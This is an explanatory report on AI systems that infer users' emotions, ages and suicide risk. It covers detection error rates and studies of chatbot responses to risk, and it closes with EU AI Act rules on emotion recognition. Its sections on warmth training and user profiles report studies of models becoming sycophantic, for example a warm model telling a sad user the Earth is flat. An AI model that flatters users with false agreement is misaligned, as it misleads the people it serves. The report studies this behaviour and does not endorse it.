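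The only error rate to emerge for ChatGPT's age-detection system came from a leak. Keegan's *Amid safety failures, ChatGPT’s planned “adult mode” caused concern within OpenAI* relays a Wall Street Journal report that the system classified minors as adults about 12% of the time. OpenAI could lower that rate by accepting weaker evidence that a user is young, but more adults would then end up in the teenage version. If a tenth of users were minors and the system misclassified 5% of adults, about a third of the accounts in the teenage version would belong to adults. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes adults who were placed there. Many objected less to the extra step than to having to give more personal information because a chatbot had misjudged them.

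The table compares the three systems.

| What the system infers | What follows | Error rate in OpenAI's descriptions | Recourse for a wrongly classified user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acute distress | A different model answers | None | No appeal described |
| Serious danger of self-harm, if the user has a trusted contact | A warning to the user, human review, then possibly a message to the contact | None | Can contact the person first, or remove them in settings |
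| Age under 18 | The teenage version of ChatGPT | None (12% of minors missed, according to the press) | A selfie or identity document, if the option is available |

The appeal process works best for age because a document can settle the question. A user who disputes a reading of her feelings, such as a judgment that she is suicidal, can offer only her own word. Reviewers may have reason to doubt it, since people in danger sometimes deny that they are.

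### Independent tests of risk detection

Ryan McBain and colleagues (2025) had 13 clinicians rate the risk in 30 questions about suicide, then put each question to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini 100 times. None of the chatbots directly answered the very-high-risk questions, and ChatGPT and Claude always answered the very-low-risk ones. But the chatbots didn't meaningfully distinguish between the levels of risk in the middle, where a message like the traveller's would fall.

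The kind of suicide risk matters as well as its level. *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk* (2025) tested a model on seven risk factors from a meta-analysis and found that the model's responses varied with the factor a user expressed. A single score for a chatbot could hide a factor that it handles badly. Jared Moore and colleagues (2025) found that chatbots could also miss an implied danger. When someone mentioned losing a job and then asked about tall bridges, some answered only the question about bridges.

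Newer models seem better at assessing risk. In *K-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of mental health conversations, the leading models assessed several kinds of risk very consistently, while weaker ones persistently failed to explore a risk once it came up. A developer who chooses a weaker model to save money may get one with this flaw.

Many of these tests use short exchanges, whereas an agent may talk with its user for months. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) cites a preregistered July 2026 study reporting that the course of a conversation makes language models worse than clinicians at detecting suicidal thoughts. OpenAI claims that its October 2025 models stayed over 95% reliable in long conversations, but that figure comes from the company's own test of replies.

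A test can count both misses and false alarms only if it includes people who are in danger and people who aren't. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026) examines an evaluation that includes both. Its 90 conversations use simulated users with one of four levels of risk, from none to immediate, and one of three levels of openness about it. The six clinicians who rated the conversations all worked for Spring Health, a mental health care company, so the work isn't fully independent of the industry.

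A simulated user's risk is known because someone assigned it, but tests with real people have to rely on clinicians' judgement, which is only an observer label. Clinicians also can't reliably predict who will attempt suicide. Joseph Franklin and colleagues (2017) reviewed 365 studies from 50 years and found that predictions based on known risk factors were only slightly better than chance. An agent can reasonably aim to notice when a user expresses a danger, but its map shouldn't contain a forecast of whether she will act on it.

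### Acting on a weak signal

The argument for acting on uncertain readings is that a missed crisis may be fatal, while most false alarms do limited and temporary harm. A gentle question can therefore be worth asking even when most alarms are false. A review by Dazzi and colleagues (2014) found no significant increase in suicidal thoughts among people whom researchers had asked about suicide, which is evidence against the worry that asking might put the idea in someone's head.

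The traveller's agent could say that it is looking for another train and ask whether she means the journey or is thinking of harming herself. If she means the journey, she loses a few seconds and still gets help. The same false alarm would annoy her much more if the agent replaced the search with a page of crisis advice. Since someone in danger may not answer truthfully, the agent could also mention a helpline without making her confirm that she needs it.

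A system needs stronger evidence for actions that would do more harm if they were mistaken. Passing the conversation to a more careful model is nearly harmless, so a weak signal is enough. A message to the user's sister can't be taken back, and it could damage their relationship or reveal something the user had chosen to keep private. Human review makes a mistaken message less likely, but it also causes a delay, and even an hour can matter in an emergency. The most useful protection in Trusted Contact, which alerts a person the user has nominated, may be the user's consent, because users choose the person while they are well and accept the risk of a false alarm in advance. People with nobody to nominate get no benefit from the feature, although they may need help most.

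Repeated false alarms can do harm even when each one is gentle. If an agent gives the same helpline number every evening to someone who is grieving, or writing a novel about a suicide, she may stop mentioning the subject, and the agent may then miss a real crisis. Nobody seems to have measured how often this happens. The agent could limit the harm by remembering for a while why she said she was raising the subject, and by not recording the alarm permanently in her emotional map. Otherwise one misread message could affect how it interprets everything she writes afterwards.

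### When the reading is right and the response backfires

Customers who have just had bad service are usually frustrated, so a chatbot that says it can tell they are frustrated is probably right. Elizabeth Han, Dezhi Yin and Han Zhang tested the effect of such remarks in three experiments published in *MIS Quarterly*, one of which used a live chatbot based on a language model. *USF study reveals chatbots with empathy can worsen customer reactions* (University of South Florida, 2026) reports that chatbots that acknowledged and mirrored customers' negative emotions often provoked reactance, the irritation people feel when something threatens their control or crosses a boundary. Customers disliked the idea that a machine could recognise their feelings, judged the chatbot less competent and were less satisfied with the service.

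Similar words from an employee can calm people down, so the problem lies partly in who says them. The setting also matters. Dariya Ovsyannikova and colleagues (2025) found that people rated AI responses as more compassionate than those of trained crisis responders. But the raters were reading replies to someone else's troubles and may not have felt exposed the way the customers did. People who seek out a chatbot to talk about their feelings may also welcome remarks that would annoy someone waiting for a refund.

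If a traveller sounds exasperated, a train-booking agent can respond more safely by adjusting what it does than by mentioning her mood. It can find the next train, keep its message short and skip the suggestion about travel insurance. If it has misread her, she still gets her train, and the mistake is much smaller than telling a calm person that she is upset.

### Warmth and factual errors

A kind tone can also make the content of a reply worse. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) trained five language models, ranging from a small Llama model to GPT-4o, to sound warmer. They took 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations, had GPT-4o rewrite each one in a friendlier style without changing the facts, and trained the models on the rewritten replies.

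Before and after this training, the researchers tested each model on general knowledge, common falsehoods, conspiracy theories and medicine. The warm versions' error rate was 7.43 percentage points higher on average across the tasks. The rise was largest for medical questions, at 8.6 points. In the abstract, the researchers report increases of 10 to 30 points, well above this average.

Each question also appeared with an added remark about the user's feelings, her relationship with the model, or the importance of the answer. The table shows how many more errors the warm models made than the original models.

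| Added to the question | Extra errors by warm models, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.43 |
| Happiness, sadness or anger (average) | 8.87 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
| High or low stakes | 7.42 |
| A remark about the user's relationship with the model (average) | 6.55 |
| Admiration for the model or deference to it | 5.24 |

Anger and happiness made no significant difference on their own, so sadness accounts for much of the emotional effect. The gap also widened to 11 points when users stated a false belief along with the question. In one of the paper's examples, a user who feels down says she thinks the Earth is flat. The original model corrects her, but the warm one sympathises and tells her she is right.

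Ibrahim and colleagues did a lot to rule out other explanations for the errors. The warm models still did well on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except for the smallest one on knowledge. Their replies were shorter, but controlling for length reduced the gap only to 6.99 points. Training three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style produced error rates between 3 points higher and 13 points lower than the originals'. Retraining alone is therefore unlikely to have caused the errors, though the two styles may differ in more than warmth.

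The models are old by the standards of 2026, and companies that build assistants use more elaborate training, so the figures may not apply to current products. The questions also had clear answers, unlike most requests for personal advice. Instructing three of the models to be warm, without any training, also tended to reduce their accuracy, although less and not as consistently. This smaller result may matter most for a user map, because an entry about emotions could act as the same instruction. If an entry records that the traveller has been low for three weeks and needs kindness, her agent may be less likely to tell her that her connection is too tight.

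### Stored profiles and agreement

A user profile can make a model more agreeable even when the profile contains no request for kindness. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, collected two weeks of real chatbot use from 38 American students, about 90 queries each. They then asked five models for advice on posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. They used another model to classify whether each reply suggested that the poster had done anything wrong.

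Adding a memory profile of a participant to the prompt increased overly agreeable replies by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT-4.1 Mini. The profile had no significant effect on Llama 4 Scout, but that model became 25% more agreeable when it received the conversations themselves. GPT-5.1 didn't change significantly with either, so the increase isn't inevitable.

In a second test, participants rated how far explanations of political topics reflected their own views. The explanations slanted towards a participant's views only when the model had inferred those views correctly, by about a quarter to half a point on a four-point scale. In this case an accurate map caused the problem, because a slanted explanation is less useful to someone who wants to understand both sides of a proposed law.

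Agreement is sometimes the right response, so more agreement doesn't necessarily mean worse replies. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) counted only agreement with claims that called for correction or doubt. The team at Meta wrote 3,298 messages for invented users, each meant to draw the model into agreeing, and tested 14 models on them. Placing a matching user profile directly before the message raised inappropriate agreement by 6.97 percentage points. An automated grader judged the replies and matched human experts about 92% and 93% of the time in two checks.

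The presence of personal material seems to be part of the cause, whatever the material contains. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that a conversation with a different invented user also increased inappropriate agreement, while a long analytical text slightly reduced it. In *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026), 57.8% of the cases came from questions on which at least three-quarters of the user profiles produced the same failing, and only 5.5% came from questions on which no more than a quarter did. Correcting the entries in a map would therefore prevent few of these failures.

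The reason models learn to behave like this is less clear. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that people who rate replies during training may reward warmth over correctness. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found only a weak preference of this kind in three large sets of human ratings, often concentrated where agreement was appropriate. They found stronger evidence with automated judges. A small Llama model trained on scores from a judge told to value qualities such as empathy and supportiveness ended up with inappropriate agreement 2.95 points higher than when the judge was told to play those qualities down. Developers who try to make assistants caring may therefore be making them too agreeable without intending to.

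One remedy is to keep the map out of the prompt when it isn't relevant. The agent can work out whether the traveller has time to change trains in six minutes without knowing that she is anxious or how she votes. It could settle the facts first, then use the map to decide how to phrase them, and check that the answer still includes the warning about the connection. These studies didn't test that arrangement.

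### Emotion recognition in European law

Since 2 February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, whether or not the systems act on what they infer. The European Commission's guidelines limit this ban to inferences from biometric data, such as faces, voices, posture or typing rhythm. Companies that break the ban risk fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

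The Act's preamble gives two main reasons. The first is that emotional expression varies between cultures and situations, and even within one person, so such systems are unreliable and may discriminate. This fits the evidence on faces and wearables. The second reason, which would apply even if the software were perfect, is that employers and schools have power over the people they monitor, who may find it hard to refuse and could be treated unfairly.

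The ban has an exception for medical and safety purposes, but the guidelines interpret it narrowly, so an employer can't use it for general monitoring of staff for stress or burnout. The Act doesn't count pain or tiredness as emotions, so a system that detects a drowsy driver falls outside the ban. The guidelines allow a call centre to track anger in its customers' voices but not in its employees'.

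Outside work and education, most biometric emotion recognition is legal but counts as high-risk. Providers will have to manage risks, test accuracy and allow for human oversight. These duties were meant to apply from August 2026, but an amendment has postponed them to 2 December 2027. A separate duty to tell people that such a system is analysing them has applied since 2 August 2026.

Plain text isn't biometric data, so a system that infers distress from the words someone types falls outside both the ban and these high-risk rules. Data protection law still applies, and an inference about a person's mental health can count as health data, which has stronger protection. Under the AI Act, if the traveller books a work trip through her employer's assistant, software that infers her mood from her voice would probably break the ban, but software that infers it from a transcript of the same words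 probably wouldn't.

Exempting written messages from the ban has some logic, because people have more control over their words than over their pulse or tone of voice. But accuracy is a poor reason for the exemption, since software misreads text too. It wrongly detects anger most often in messages from speakers of African American Vernacular English. An employer that avoids the ban by analyzing chat logs instead of voices could still treat staff unfairly because of feelings they never had.
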